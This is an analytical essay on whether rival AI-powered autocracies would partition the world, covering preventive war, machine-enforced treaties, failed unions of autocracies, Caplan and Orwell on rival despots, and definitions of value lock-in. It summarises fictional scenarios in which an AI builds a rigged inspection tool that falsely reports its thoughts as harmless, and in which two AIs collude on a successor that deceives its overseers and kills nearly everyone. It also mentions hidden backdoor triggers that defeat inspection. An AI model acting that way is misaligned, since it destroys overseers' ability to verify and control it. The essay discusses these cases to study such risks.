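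Conceding a source of power can also be dangerous. In the earlier case, a regime with resources of 3 faces a rival with 1, and γ, the weight of a material advantage in war, is 2. The stronger regime can expect to hold 3.6 after a war, so the weaker might offer 0.6 to avoid one. But the stronger regime, now holding 3.6, could expect 3.95 from a second war, and could demand nearly everything that remained. The weaker regime may therefore prefer fighting to making the first concession. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because its leaders expected him to use them to press for more. This led to a costly war that, in Fearon's judgement, both sides wished to avoid. AI autocracies might refuse to concede chip factories or launch sites for the same reason.

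Robert Powell (2006) showed that all three cases share the same basic mechanism. Bargaining power is about to shift, and the side that will gain cannot credibly promise not to use its added power.

The historical evidence for preventive war is suggestive. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as one. Fearon is more careful about 1914. Fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders readier to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fear of decline probably leads to war mostly by making rulers reckless in quarrels that have other causes.

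AI could produce shifts in power far larger than any that worried the Kaiser. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. No one could then hold it to treaties it had signed earlier. Its rivals might gladly accept a share of the resulting wealth if they could be sure of getting it, but without that assurance some might prefer to go to war before it gained the advantage.

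A rising regime could try to avoid a preventive attack by giving away some of its new strength. In the balance-of-power politics of earlier centuries, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains, which Fearon interprets as serving this purpose. If A shared enough chips or AI models to keep its chance of winning at 0.85 or below, B could in principle keep at least 0.32 later and might wait. But that is the best case for B. If A could dictate terms after the shift, B would get only what it could expect from a war, and A would have to give up its whole gain to reassure B.

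### Treaties that machines enforce

Two regimes that divide the world have no third party to enforce an agreement between them, but they might build one. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, speculatively, that parties with serious disagreements could jointly design AI systems to carry out a compromise and give them enough military power to enforce it. The parties would not have to find an existing neutral judge, because an AI could be given almost any goal. In the example, an enforcer that held A to 0.6 after its rise would remove B's reason to attack.

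MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes a treaty with no separate enforcer. Each country keeps its own forces, but every military and law-enforcement AI on both sides has upholding the treaty among its goals. If one country's ruler ordered an invasion, that country's own army would refuse. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI's goals from its neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Some such treaties would probably suit both sides, since they would avoid the waste of war and economic conflict, and they need not be permanent.

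A ruler who had become a digital mind might even build the treaty into its own preferences. In the same essay, MacAskill expects digital people to be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely and make some of them permanent. His examples are religious zealots and political extremists, but a ruler could also give itself a permanent aversion to crossing a certain border. The rival would want to inspect the result and check that no unaltered copy had been kept.

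Every version depends on inspecting the AI's goals. A joint enforcer is easier to inspect, because both sides can watch it being built and need to understand only one design. With treaty-bound national armies, each side must examine everything the other deploys and re-examine it after every update. Inspectors could use the same simulated crises that a regime would use to test its own machines. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that they could also hold thousands of conversations with separate copies of the AI and run some copies through simulated years.

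Sceptics can reply that this works much better on one's own machines than on a rival's. A regime knows how it trained its own systems, while a foreign inspector has to worry about a hidden trigger that no test sets off. The inspectors' tools may also be rigged. In the fictional forecast AI 2027, which follows an AI race between the United States and China, an AI called Agent-5 builds a fake inspection tool that gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the AI's thoughts are harmless. The story is not evidence that this would happen, but it illustrates a weakness, since perhaps only other AIs with interests of their own could check a superintelligence. Inspectors who learn enough about an army to trust it have also probably learned how to defeat it, which is the same problem that troubled Japan in 1904.

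Under an agreement, neither side can be allowed to keep a hidden force large enough to matter. AI 2027 describes a way to prevent this in a passage on how superintelligences might make treaties. The two sides would replace their old AI systems with treaty-bound ones step by step, each watching the other. Once most of a country's machines were running the new AI, it would search for any data centre that the government had kept back.

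A gradual handover makes cheating less attractive with each step. Suppose the two sides are equally strong and one of them cheats when both have replaced 30 per cent of their forces. The cheat has only the other 70 per cent of its own forces. It faces the 30 per cent that now enforces the treaty, plus all of the other side's forces, for a total of 130 per cent. With γ at 2, it would win about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent if it had cheated after replacing 10 per cent of its forces and 50 per cent before the handover began. A side that moves a little ahead of the other isn't left defenceless, because its new machines would still resist an invasion.

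A sceptic would object that the calculation treats all forces as alike. A single hidden laboratory with the best model, or with an engineered plague, could be more powerful than many ordinary data centres. AI weights are also easy to copy and hide. Striking first could matter more than the ratio of forces, which would make the early stages very dangerous.

Timing may be the most serious obstacle. B's reason to attack arises before A pulls ahead, so the enforcement system has to be ready by then. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to improve explosively. But an AI able to enforce such an agreement might appear only after the explosion was under way. Two rivals that had become fully entrenched at similar strength would be better placed, since they would already know how to make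 armies of loyal machines and would have more time to learn how to check each other's.

The autocrats would still have to want an enforced treaty. An entrenched autocracy is secure because its army obeys only the ruler, but enforcing a treaty requires an army that will sometimes refuse the ruler's orders. A ruler who is gaining power might also prefer to keep that progress secret, since a rival who doesn't see the shift coming has no reason to attack. Inspection would end that secrecy, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* accepts that greater openness could backfire by alarming the side that is behind. *AGI and Lock-in* judges that the difficulty of reaching agreement is a significantly larger obstacle to permanent institutions than their cost.

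Real diplomacy had barely begun by late 2026. The United States and China are the powers most likely to need such an agreement, though the United States is not an autocracy. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that after a summit that month, the American government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice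 of America (November 2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement from the talks included this.

None of these commitments comes with inspection or enforcement. The idea of permanent human control also weighs against the treaties described here, which work only if a ruler cannot override the machines.

### Why merge when a border would do

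If two rulers can make a border agreement last, they already avoid the losses of war. A merger must offer something more, and at least one of them must give up supreme power to get it. Fearon thinks rulers can divide almost anything they fight over, since they can split land, pay each other, link one dispute to another or take turns. The standard example of something hard to divide is a throne. A quarrel over which prince should rule Spain set off the Franco-Prussian war, and nobody proposed that the two candidates take turns. Rulers negotiating a border can divide the territory as finely as they like, but those negotiating a merger must decide who will rule.

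*The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) describes a trade-off in the size of states. Defence, courts and administration cost less per person when more people pay for them, so if cost were all that mattered, a single world government would be the most efficient arrangement. But everyone in a state must live under the same government and laws, and a larger population usually disagrees more about what those should be.

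Autocrats care less than voters do about this disagreement. The model in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) predicts that democratisation leads to secessions. It also predicts that rulers who mainly want revenue, whom economists call Leviathans after Hobbes, prefer states that are inefficiently large for their subjects. These rulers collect taxes from a bigger territory and can largely ignore the people their policies make unhappy. Spolaore gives the Ottoman government as an example of an autocracy that could tolerate very diverse minorities. A regime that designed the minds of most of its subjects could abolish the disagreement, and then nothing in the model would limit its size.

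This explains why a ruler would want a larger state, but not why a ruler would give up power to join one. An Independent Institute review of Alesina and Spolaore's later book, *The Size of Nations*, objects that dictators have to compete with each other for territory. David Friedman proposed in 1977 that territory tends to pass, through purchase or war, to whichever ruler can extract the most revenue from it. This might produce a single regime if one ruler were much better at doing so than the rest. If two automated states are about equally efficient, neither can pay the other enough to give up its territory.

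A simple example suggests that a merger might add little beyond what a treaty provides. Suppose two regimes each collect 50 in revenue, spend 10 on administration and spend 10 on arming against each other. Each ruler has 30 left. If an enforceable treaty cuts each side's military spending to 2, each has 38. If they merge, they need no army against each other and can run a joint administration for 15, which leaves 85, or 42.5 each. The treaty therefore saves 16 of the 25 units that a merger would save. To gain the remaining 4.5 each, at least one ruler would have to give up supreme power.

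The numbers are invented, and the savings from scale could be larger. Two rival regimes might duplicate enormous amounts of research, for instance. But they could also trade results across a secure border, just as a small country can sell to the world without annexing it. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, the number of countries rises with economic integration for this reason. *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1996) concludes that countries should tend to break up when international conflict becomes less likely. An agreement that made the border safe would therefore weaken the case for merging.

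Outside threats, by contrast, encourage states to unite. Spolaore traces this idea back to the Roman historian Sallust, who thought fear of Carthage had held the Republic together. He follows it through Machiavelli to Ronald Reagan, who told the United Nations in 1987 that an alien threat would make the world's differences vanish. Two autocracies might therefore merge out of fear of a third, but if only two were left, they would have no outsider to fear.

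The junior partner in a merger also faces a worse commitment problem than it would as a separate state. Spolaore describes how a government might persuade a region to stay in a larger country by promising lower taxes, then break the promise once leaving had become difficult, because taxes are easier to change than borders. An outside guarantee can help. A 1971 treaty between Italy and Austria protected the German-speaking province of Bolzano and allowed disputes to go to the International Court of Justice. An autocrat who gave up his army in return for a palace and a pension would have no such court, so his pension would be safe only if it had an enforcer that the senior partner could not redirect.

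That suggests a different kind of merger, in which a shared AI rules in place of both autocrats. AI 2027 describes one in which, by 2029, the United States and China have filled the world with drones and new missiles, and each depends on a superintelligence for advice. The two AIs propose that a common successor, Consensus-1, replace them both. They design it together, officially to want both countries to flourish, and each country swaps out its old AI under international monitoring. The AIs have made a real compromise with each other, because neither wanted to fight, and the humans take it for a triumph of diplomacy. But Consensus-1 serves the two AIs' goals, not those of the people who think they control it, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

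As a model for human autocrats, the story is less encouraging to merger than it seems. The AIs want certain things done, and a successor that does them is as good as doing them in person. A ruler who wanted more temples or more copies of some favoured kind of mind might reason in the same way, and accept a successor that gave both sides' aims some weight. A ruler who wanted to be obeyed could not. Merger by shared AI would also be nearly impossible to reverse, so a cautious ruler would have to be very sure of the design before giving up an army that already worked. (Some value systems could gain by trading within one order, but this is a reason for trade as much as for union.)

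In the alternative ending of AI 2027, the rivals settle without merging. The American AI is stronger, and the United States gives China's AI some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation now. Such a bargain is attractive because space is so large that a small share of it could satisfy a weaker rival. But the weaker party must cooperate before it receives its share, so the bargain depends on whether the stronger party can bind itself to keep its promise.

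A halfway arrangement would keep ownership divided but centralise enforcement. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) imagines a race in which two other American companies are only a month behind the leader. A reader's comment on the scenario describes how Consensus-1 might police the result. It would limit one AI to 25 per cent of the resources of space and another to 50 per cent, and leave the rest to be shared out through human institutions. Autocrats might accept this more readily than a full merger, since each would keep control of a fixed share. They would create a singleton in Bostrom's sense but still rule their own people much as before.

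### Unions that autocrats have tried

Nobody has tried to merge entrenched AI autocracies, but ordinary autocrats have tried several times to unite their countries. Four attempts are especially useful because in each the partners shared a language, a doctrine or a strong popular wish for unity.

Egypt and Syria became the United Arab Republic in February 1958. Syria had a weak parliamentary government and a divided army rather than a settled autocracy. A group of its officers flew to Cairo to ask for union, partly because they feared that the country was falling apart and that the communists would benefit. Egypt's ruler, Gamal Abdel Nasser, agreed only on condition that Syria dissolve its parties and that its army leave politics. Syria's president stepped down with the title of First Arab Citizen. Egyptians soon held much of the real power in Damascus, and in September 1961 Syrian officers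 staged a coup and took Syria out of the union. The merger happened because Syria's leaders were desperate enough to give up their independence, and it failed when Egypt used the power they had given it.

The two Yemens fit the commitment problem most closely. The north, under Ali Abdullah Saleh, had roughly four times the population of the Marxist south, which was losing its Soviet support. They united in May 1990 and divided the top posts almost equally, with Saleh as president and the southern leader, Ali Salem al-Beidh, as vice-president. The two armies stayed separate. The southern party came third in the 1993 election, which made the equal division look harder to justify, and al-Beidh withdrew to Aden. The two leaders signed a new agreement in Jordan in February 1994, but war broke out within months. The south declared independence, and northern forces captured Aden in July. The south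 had accepted a generous share of power in 1990, but nothing obliged the north to maintain that share after unification.

Plans for a Balkan federation after the Second World War stalled over Bulgaria's status. The communist leaders of Yugoslavia and Bulgaria, Josip Broz Tito and Georgi Dimitrov, agreed in principle to unite, but the Yugoslavs wanted Bulgaria to join as Yugoslavia's seventh republic, while the Bulgarians wanted a federation of two equal states. Stalin first rebuked them for acting without permission, then early in 1948 pressed for an immediate union, which Tito refused because it might have let Moscow control Yugoslavia through Bulgaria. The Soviet–Yugoslav split that summer ended the project.

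Rival branches of the Ba'ath party governed Syria and Iraq, and the two countries hated each other. But in October 1978, alarmed by Egypt's move towards peace with Israel, they signed a charter of joint action and began to plan a single state. A union would probably have pushed aside Saddam Hussein, then second in command in Iraq. In July 1979 Saddam replaced the ageing president, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, announced that he had uncovered a plot with Syrian backing, and had many senior party members executed. The talks collapsed, and Syria sided with Iran in the war between Iran and Iraq that began the following year.

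The four cases support the view that autocrats find it hard to share power even when they share an ideology. Disloyal officers ended the union of Egypt and Syria, and an ambitious deputy ended the one between Syria and Iraq, but entrenched autocracies with obedient machines and ageless rulers would have neither. The causes of the quarrel over Bulgaria's rank and the erosion of the Yemeni bargain would remain, because they lay in what the leaders themselves wanted and could promise.

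These failures were also picked from a larger set that includes unions that lasted. Tanganyika and Zanzibar united in 1964 to form Tanzania and are still together. Six Gulf emirates, all of them autocracies, formed the United Arab Emirates in December 1971 as British forces left. A seventh joined early the next year, and the federation still exists. Its rulers feared an outside danger, and Abu Dhabi, a very rich member, paid many of the bills. Rulers in both unions also gave up less, since each Gulf ruling family kept its own emirate and Zanzibar kept its own president and government. Bahrain and Qatar took part in the Gulf negotiations but chose independence. The unions that lasted let local rulers keep some power, which makes them better precedents for a treaty-bound partition with a common authority than for a merger in which one autocrat replaces the other.

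## Whether rivals weaken or strengthen one another's rule

A partition with secure borders can still end if the regimes inside it change. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 with thousands of nuclear weapons and no foreign army on its soil. Rivals might hasten such a collapse by tempting a regime's leaders or outpacing them, or prevent one by giving each ruler an enemy to blame.

### Why free neighbours trouble a dictator

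In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, Bryan Caplan argues that rivals weaken totalitarian rule. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concludes that these systems changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because their economies failed. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that got out of control. Nazi Germany lost a war before it faced a succession.

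Caplan thinks the new leaders softened mainly because those at the top of the party had the best view of the outside world. They lost faith in their own system when they saw that freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can protect a few generations of future leaders from such demoralising influences by shutting the world out, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But totalitarian states are bad at inventing things, and one that cannot borrow from abroad may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves. Caplan calls this trade-off the totalitarian dilemma.

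A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma. Its leaders would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without a rival overtaking it. Stagnation might even help it stay in power, because a rule against all change is easier to apply correctly than a rule against dangerous change. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the great political danger.

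The historical evidence for this is thin, as Caplan admits, because the collapses in the Soviet bloc were so connected that they count as roughly one case. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan also quotes a reader's competing explanation of why successors soften. In this account, a dictator gets rid of everyone nearly as ruthless as himself, both while rising and in office, so whoever is left to succeed him is milder. North Korea may be an exception because its rulers could choose and train their own sons.

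If successors soften because they envy free countries, they would stop softening once no free countries were left, even if the world were still divided among rival autocracies. If they soften because the founder killed all the hard men, totalitarian states would tend to soften at each change of leader, whoever their neighbours were. In either case, a ruler who never died would prevent the softening. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition.

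### What an autocratic rival can still do

Rivals can threaten a regime in several ways, some of which don't require the rival to be free. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy distinguishes rivals that overthrow a totalitarian government by force, as happened to Germany, from rivals whose example makes its subjects restless and its rulers willing to reform, as in the Soviet bloc. Rivals can also subvert a regime from within, or force it to keep up with their technology.

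Invasion plainly doesn't need a free country. It was Stalin's army that took Berlin.

Rivals can also try to subvert one another. In 1917 the Kaiser's government let Lenin cross Germany by train, hoping he would take Russia out of the war. An autocrat who subverts a neighbour will usually want a puppet there rather than a free country, so success would move the world from partition towards hegemony. Entrenched AI autocracies would have no discontented officers to bribe. But if an army consists of copies of one AI model, every copy has the same weaknesses, and a rival who learned to corrupt one could perhaps corrupt them all. A regime could protect itself by using several models, though it would then have more systems to inspect.

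The example of a better life abroad is the pressure most likely to disappear. A neighboring state can exert it without being a democracy, as long as life there looks better. Deng visited Singapore in 1978 and later held it up as a model, although one party had governed it since 1959. North Koreans have fled into China, which is also an autocracy but much richer. Caplan expects that if only totalitarian states were left, their elites would see the same poverty and misery everywhere and would not be disillusioned. Ordinary authoritarian regimes face only a weak form of the dilemma, because many already offer their people reasonable prosperity and can safely let them look abroad.

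AI would further weaken the pull of a better life, because an ageless ruler appoints no heirs and loyal machines do not envy foreigners. Caplan also values competition between governments because it pushes them to treat people well enough to keep them and their capital. But a ruler whose workers are machines loses little when people leave, and a rival gains little by taking them in. The ruler could still be swayed, however. Khrushchev served Stalin loyally for many years before denouncing him, so a leader can change course without being replaced. An immortal autocrat might do so after watching a neighbour do better for a few centuries.

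The pressure to keep up technologically would remain and might grow. Caplan expects that totalitarian states in a divided world would need only to keep pace with other stagnant societies. But such societies perform badly partly because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. AI advisers need not fear prison, and if rulers built them to be candid, AI autocracies might invent very quickly. Two regimes might start equal, with one growing at 3 per cent a year and the other at 2 per cent because it restricts research to protect its doctrine. The first would be about 2.7 times as large after a century and nearly 19 times as large after three. With γ at 2, the slower regime's border would be safe after three centuries only if each unit of defence were worth more than four units of attack.

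A regime might avoid that choice by letting its engineers think freely about machines and nothing else. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the ruling Party tolerates honest enquiry only in matters such as war and police espionage. Caplan finds this division realistic, and observes on Econlib that plenty of brilliant scientists today repeat popular platitudes about public policy. Stalin also got nuclear weapons very quickly by putting them ahead of everything else. The dilemma may therefore be milder than Caplan's chapter suggests. AI could make it milder still, since a system can design engines without any information about foreign politics. That would not work for systems that plan strategy or bargain with the rival, because those tasks require an understanding of how the rival thinks.

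Caplan thinks secession also endangers a totalitarian partition, because each additional country might liberalise and make the rest look bad. If every state has a 1 per cent chance of liberalising in each century, the chance that at least one does so over a thousand years is 26 per cent with three states and 95 per cent with thirty. Regimes policed by loyal machines would presumably lose few provinces. Settlements in deep space would be the most likely to break away, if distance made them hard to supervise.

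### Burnham, Orwell and the three superstates

The idea that rivals might keep one another in power comes from the 1940s. In *The Managerial Revolution*, written in 1940, the American writer James Burnham predicted that managers, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers would replace capitalists as the ruling class and govern a few superstates centred on the industrial regions of Europe, Asia and America. According to Orwell's *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), Burnham also predicted that the superstates would fight over the unclaimed parts of the world but would probably be unable to conquer one another completely.

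The atomic bomb gave Orwell a reason to expect something similar in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945). He argues that despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Muskets helped the American and French revolutions succeed, whereas tanks and bombers favour the state. The bomb seemed to need an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage. Orwell thought that two or three "monstrous super-states" would probably tacitly agree never to use it on one another, though they could still use it, or threaten to, against people who could not retaliate. Subject peoples would lose all power to revolt, and the rulers, unable to conquer each other, would go on dividing the world between them in a "peace that is no peace". He saw nothing that would upset the balance except slow changes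 in population.

By this rule, AI favours despots as long as it needs enormous data centres, but would favour them less if a stolen copy of a model could run on cheap equipment.

These forecasts have a mixed record. Burnham had expected Germany to win the war, and to attack and defeat the Soviet Union only after beating Britain. By the winter of 1944 he was predicting that the Soviet Union would conquer all of Eurasia. Orwell lists these errors and blames them on a habit of assuming that whatever is happening will continue. Orwell's own 1945 essay is open to the same criticism, because it extends a trend in which the number of states able to wage war on a grand scale had fallen from five to three and might ultimately fall to two. Since then, the number of independent countries has risen several-fold and one of the superstates has broken up. But the unspoken agreement not to use the bomb has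 held so far.

*Nineteen Eighty-Four*, published in 1949, works as a thought experiment about such a world. The novel describes a mechanism that could make the world last, but it is not evidence that it would, because Orwell chose the outcome. Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia are so evenly matched, and have such strong natural defences, that no two of them could conquer the third. Each has nearly all the raw materials it needs, so they fight only over border regions and the labour there. By fighting endlessly, the three states prop one another up "like three sheaves of corn". The war uses up goods that might have made people comfortable, keeps the population fanatical, and gives the rulers a reason to forbid contact with foreigners.

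The war also allows the rulers to deny plain facts and let technology stagnate. A government that believed nonsense used to risk losing its next war, but if nobody can lose, rulers need only stay at the same low military level as their rivals.

Caplan accepts part of this. On Econlib, he writes that he thinks such regimes stay in power by filling their subjects' heads with fear of vicious foreign enemies, not by keeping them stupefied by poverty. On this view, contact with foreigners would not seriously endanger a regime like Oceania's. That fits his theory of succession, since the foreigners in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* live no better than anyone else.

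Caplan finds the nuclear truce the least plausible part of the story. In the novel, the superstates fight a nuclear war and then stop, because their rulers realise that a few more bombs would end organised society. Caplan doubts that leaders reckless enough to start such a war would be prudent enough to stop. The first to suggest a ceasefire would probably face a charge of treason, and the others would fear that the enemy would see it as weakness or break it. But this objection concerns how the balance begins, and rivals who had never fought a nuclear war could reach the same balance more easily.

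Caplan thinks nuclear weapons can protect a backward government, and calls it a law of modern geopolitics that nobody invades a nuclear power. Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in 2024, but like other recent attacks on nuclear powers, this never threatened the state itself. If nuclear weapons keep a regime safe however far it falls behind, they remove the danger of isolation, which is half of Caplan's dilemma. North Korea has been isolated and poor for decades, and the same family still rules it.

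One reader of the commentary asks why the superstates need real enemies, when a government that fakes everything else could fake the war. Another, John Alcorn, points out that fear of enemies at home also serves totalitarian rulers. A single world regime could use either method, so a real foreign enemy would be useful but not necessary. Herb Kahler, a reader replying to Caplan's summary of the chapter on Econlib (2005), argues instead that without foreign enemies, a would-be despot has no excuse for seizing extraordinary powers. His argument is more persuasive about how a tyranny begins than about how an established one survives. An entrenched AI autocracy would have little use for the excuse, because its police would obey whether or not anybody feared foreigners.

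The mechanism also depends on conquest being impossible, not just difficult. If one superstate might find a decisive weapon, the others must keep advancing. The novel's rulers do not seem to trust the balance. The Party still aims to conquer the whole Earth, and its scientists are looking for a way to kill several hundred million people in a few seconds without warning. Caplan, discussing an earlier passage on Econlib, notes that the real Cold War was not a stalemate. The Soviet bloc gained about 25 countries between 1945 and 1989 and then collapsed.

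If a regime can be defeated, rivals may strengthen it by making its delusions dangerous. Orwell's superstates lack this pressure because they cannot conquer one another. Burnham conceded in 1942 that Germany might have avoided some of its worst strategic errors if it had allowed freedom of speech. A ruler who knows that a rival will exploit every mistake has a strong reason to want honest advice. This could make an autocracy more competent and more durable, provided it survived its early mistakes.

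### Change that nobody chose

A regime can survive its rivals and still lose what it was trying to preserve. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition has taken the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A negotiated compromise doesn't count as evolutionary, even if it leaves everybody dissatisfied.

Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they were more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although no one had chosen this for humanity and most people would probably have refused it.

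Competition could have a permanent effect in two ways. It might settle into a lasting equilibrium if technology stopped changing and the same practices stayed advantageous. Or it might change what the competitors want, so that even if they later became free to choose, they would act on values that competition had given them.

Entrenched autocracies look well protected against the second, since they exist to keep their values fixed. There would also be very little natural selection between them, because selection needs many varied competitors that reproduce, and these would be only three regimes that never die or divide. But selection could act quickly among the AI systems inside each regime. Assadi imagines digital minds that can easily copy themselves and be modified to suit their tasks better. Competition might make them more focused, more devoted to work or more afraid of failure, and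 remove traits that did not help, much as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious.

A ruler whose rival relied on AI systems would be under pressure to rely on them too, and to let them make more of the decisions. Each new version would need testing for loyalty, and a ruler in a hurry would test less. Suppose one update in a thousand changes the systems' goals in a way that nobody notices. A regime without rivals could stop after a hundred updates, with a 90 per cent chance that no such change had occurred. If competition pushed it to make a thousand updates, that chance would fall to 37 per cent. The regime might then keep its name, flag and official doctrine while the systems running it pursued different goals.

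A ruler with firm goals may be able to protect them from competitive pressure, an idea Assadi traces to Carl Shulman. The regime could adopt every practice that competition rewards, but only as a means, and turn to its real aims once it was safe. Regimes with very different aims would then build much the same economy for the first thousand years. This strategy would preserve a regime's values if it eventually became safe, but otherwise the regime would spend its existence preparing to act on them.

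Many countries today restrict civilian nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably help their economies. This might suggest that competition is not so demanding, but Assadi replies that present conditions may be unusual. People are far richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes too fast for any set of practices to displace the others. If invention slowed, the most competitive practices would have much longer to spread.

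If an evolutionary future is certain when all three of Assadi's brakes (world government, strong coordination and a strong defensive advantage) are missing, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. A partition has no world government by definition, so that chance depends only on the other two. Someone who gives a 50 per cent chance that the regimes will fail to coordinate, and a 60 per cent chance that defence will not be strong enough if they do, should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 30 per cent or more.

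A treaty that only fixed borders would not be enough, because the regimes could keep racing to build better AI. They would also have to limit that race and verify that the limits held. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that shows how difficult verification can be. Entrants had to write warhead-inspection software that looked honest to expert readers but secretly passed fakes. The winning program altered the amount of data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a nuclear warhead. Assadi also considers whether better evidence or moral reflection might bring people's aims closer together and so make coordination easier. Regimes that had permanently fixed their values could not converge in this way.

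A defensive advantage would protect each autocracy from its rivals without any agreement. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. If the advantage were that complete, each autocracy could ignore the others and test its machines as slowly as it liked. The expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach, but only in tens of billions of years, which leaves a very long time for competition.

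Assadi, citing Caplan, warns that promoting a world government to stop this process could lead to global tyranny. Caplan wants rival states to survive because one of them may be free enough to show the others a better way to live. When every rival is an entrenched autocracy, that benefit mostly disappears, but the competition that worries Assadi continues.

### Whether rivalry is itself a lock-in

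Arguably, competition among states, rather than any single state, has already locked in the world. A state that leaves the competition risks conquest or irrelevance, and no powerful state will hand its power to an international body that could end the competition. Governments have changed their religions and economic systems, but they still arm against one another. On this view, a partition among AI autocracies would continue a lock-in that began long ago.

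However, competitive systems have usually turned into something else. European states fought each other for centuries, and most of them now belong to the European Union. Caplan, who fears this kind of integration, writes in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume that Europe's peoples have moved perhaps half-way to regional government without military conquest. A claim of lock-in therefore needs a mechanism that would prevent the next change, and competition between states today does not provide one.

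Entrenched autocracy might help keep a rivalry going. Europe turned away from rivalry under new leaders who answered to voters, after a ruinous war and with an American army to protect them. Ageless rulers with obedient machines would have no successors and would not answer to voters. Even so, their rivalry could end in conquest or in a treaty enforced by machines. It would be permanent only if both remained impossible, perhaps because invention had stopped and no side could trust another's inspectors.

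If defence also took almost no resources, the regimes would have little to compete over, and their rivalry would eventually end even though the border was permanent. Competition would be permanent only if each border held because both sides kept arming, and neither could safely stop first. In that case, if each regime needed half its output to deter the other, both would keep using that half for deterrence for as long as they had any output, even if they never fought.

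## Whether a permanent partition meets the definitions of global lock-in and existential catastrophe

If two regimes stayed armed against each other forever, no one would ever rule the whole world. This standoff might be about as bad as the permanent tyranny people usually imagine, with one dictator at the top. Anyone estimating total existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or something comparably bad and lasting, has to decide whether to count it. Most definitions in use cover it, though they were written mainly with a single regime in mind. They differ more on whether they cover a world where some free people survive.

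### Several rulers, one small set of values

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, defines global value lock-in as a narrowing of the values that powerful actors might hold. Before lock-in, they might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. The definition applies regardless of how many powerful actors there are.

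Suppose a well-informed observer could list 1,000 value systems today, each with a real chance of guiding some great power in the distant future. Two of them are left in world (b), where two regimes with opposed doctrines share the planet, and one would be left under a single regime. Both reductions are very large, so a partition can be a global value lock-in, as a world dictatorship can. World (a), with its three superstates, is an even clearer case because its rulers hold nearly the same doctrine.

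Global value lock-in doesn't require permanent borders either. If one regime in world (b) conquers the other, the list shrinks from two to one, and the winner's values were already on it. If the two merge and adopt a compromise that the observer could have foreseen, that compromise was on the list too. Global value lock-in is therefore easier to reach than a permanent partition. It has happened once every powerful actor is an entrenched autocracy with fixed values, even if they later fight. Whether defences and treaties hold will determine which doctrine survives and how much territory it gets.

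World (c) also qualifies, provided that the dominant regime has fixed its own values. Its clients may hold different values, but they aren't powerful enough to act on them.

The assumption that values are fixed is the most likely to fail. Rivalry might force regimes to rely on AI systems whose goals drift, and a regime that drifted somewhere unforeseen would have left the set. *AGI and Lock-in* also describes how the world's values might instead stabilise without anyone planning it. This could happen if technology were mature, people no longer died, anyone could easily give AI systems any goal, and those systems were equally good at gaining power whatever their ultimate goals. The last condition matters most for rival regimes, because competition would then favour no doctrine over another and give no ruler a reason to change.

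The authors reserve the term for lock-ins that last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the future is. A partition that gave way to open societies after 10,000 years would not count, however terrible those years were.

### When the division is what lasts

A division can become permanent even if nobody's values do. *AGI and Lock-in* gives an example in which many independent groups settle space in different directions, making global coordination permanently infeasible. Their departure removes most of the uncertainty about whether humanity will ever form a singleton, because after that it almost certainly won't. This meets the paper's general definition of lock-in, which requires only that most of the uncertainty about an important feature of the future has gone.

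Since no later craft could overtake ones travelling at nearly the speed of light, the lock-in happens at launch, perhaps thousands of years before the settlers arrive. The people who stayed behind could still send messages, but they couldn't enforce anything.

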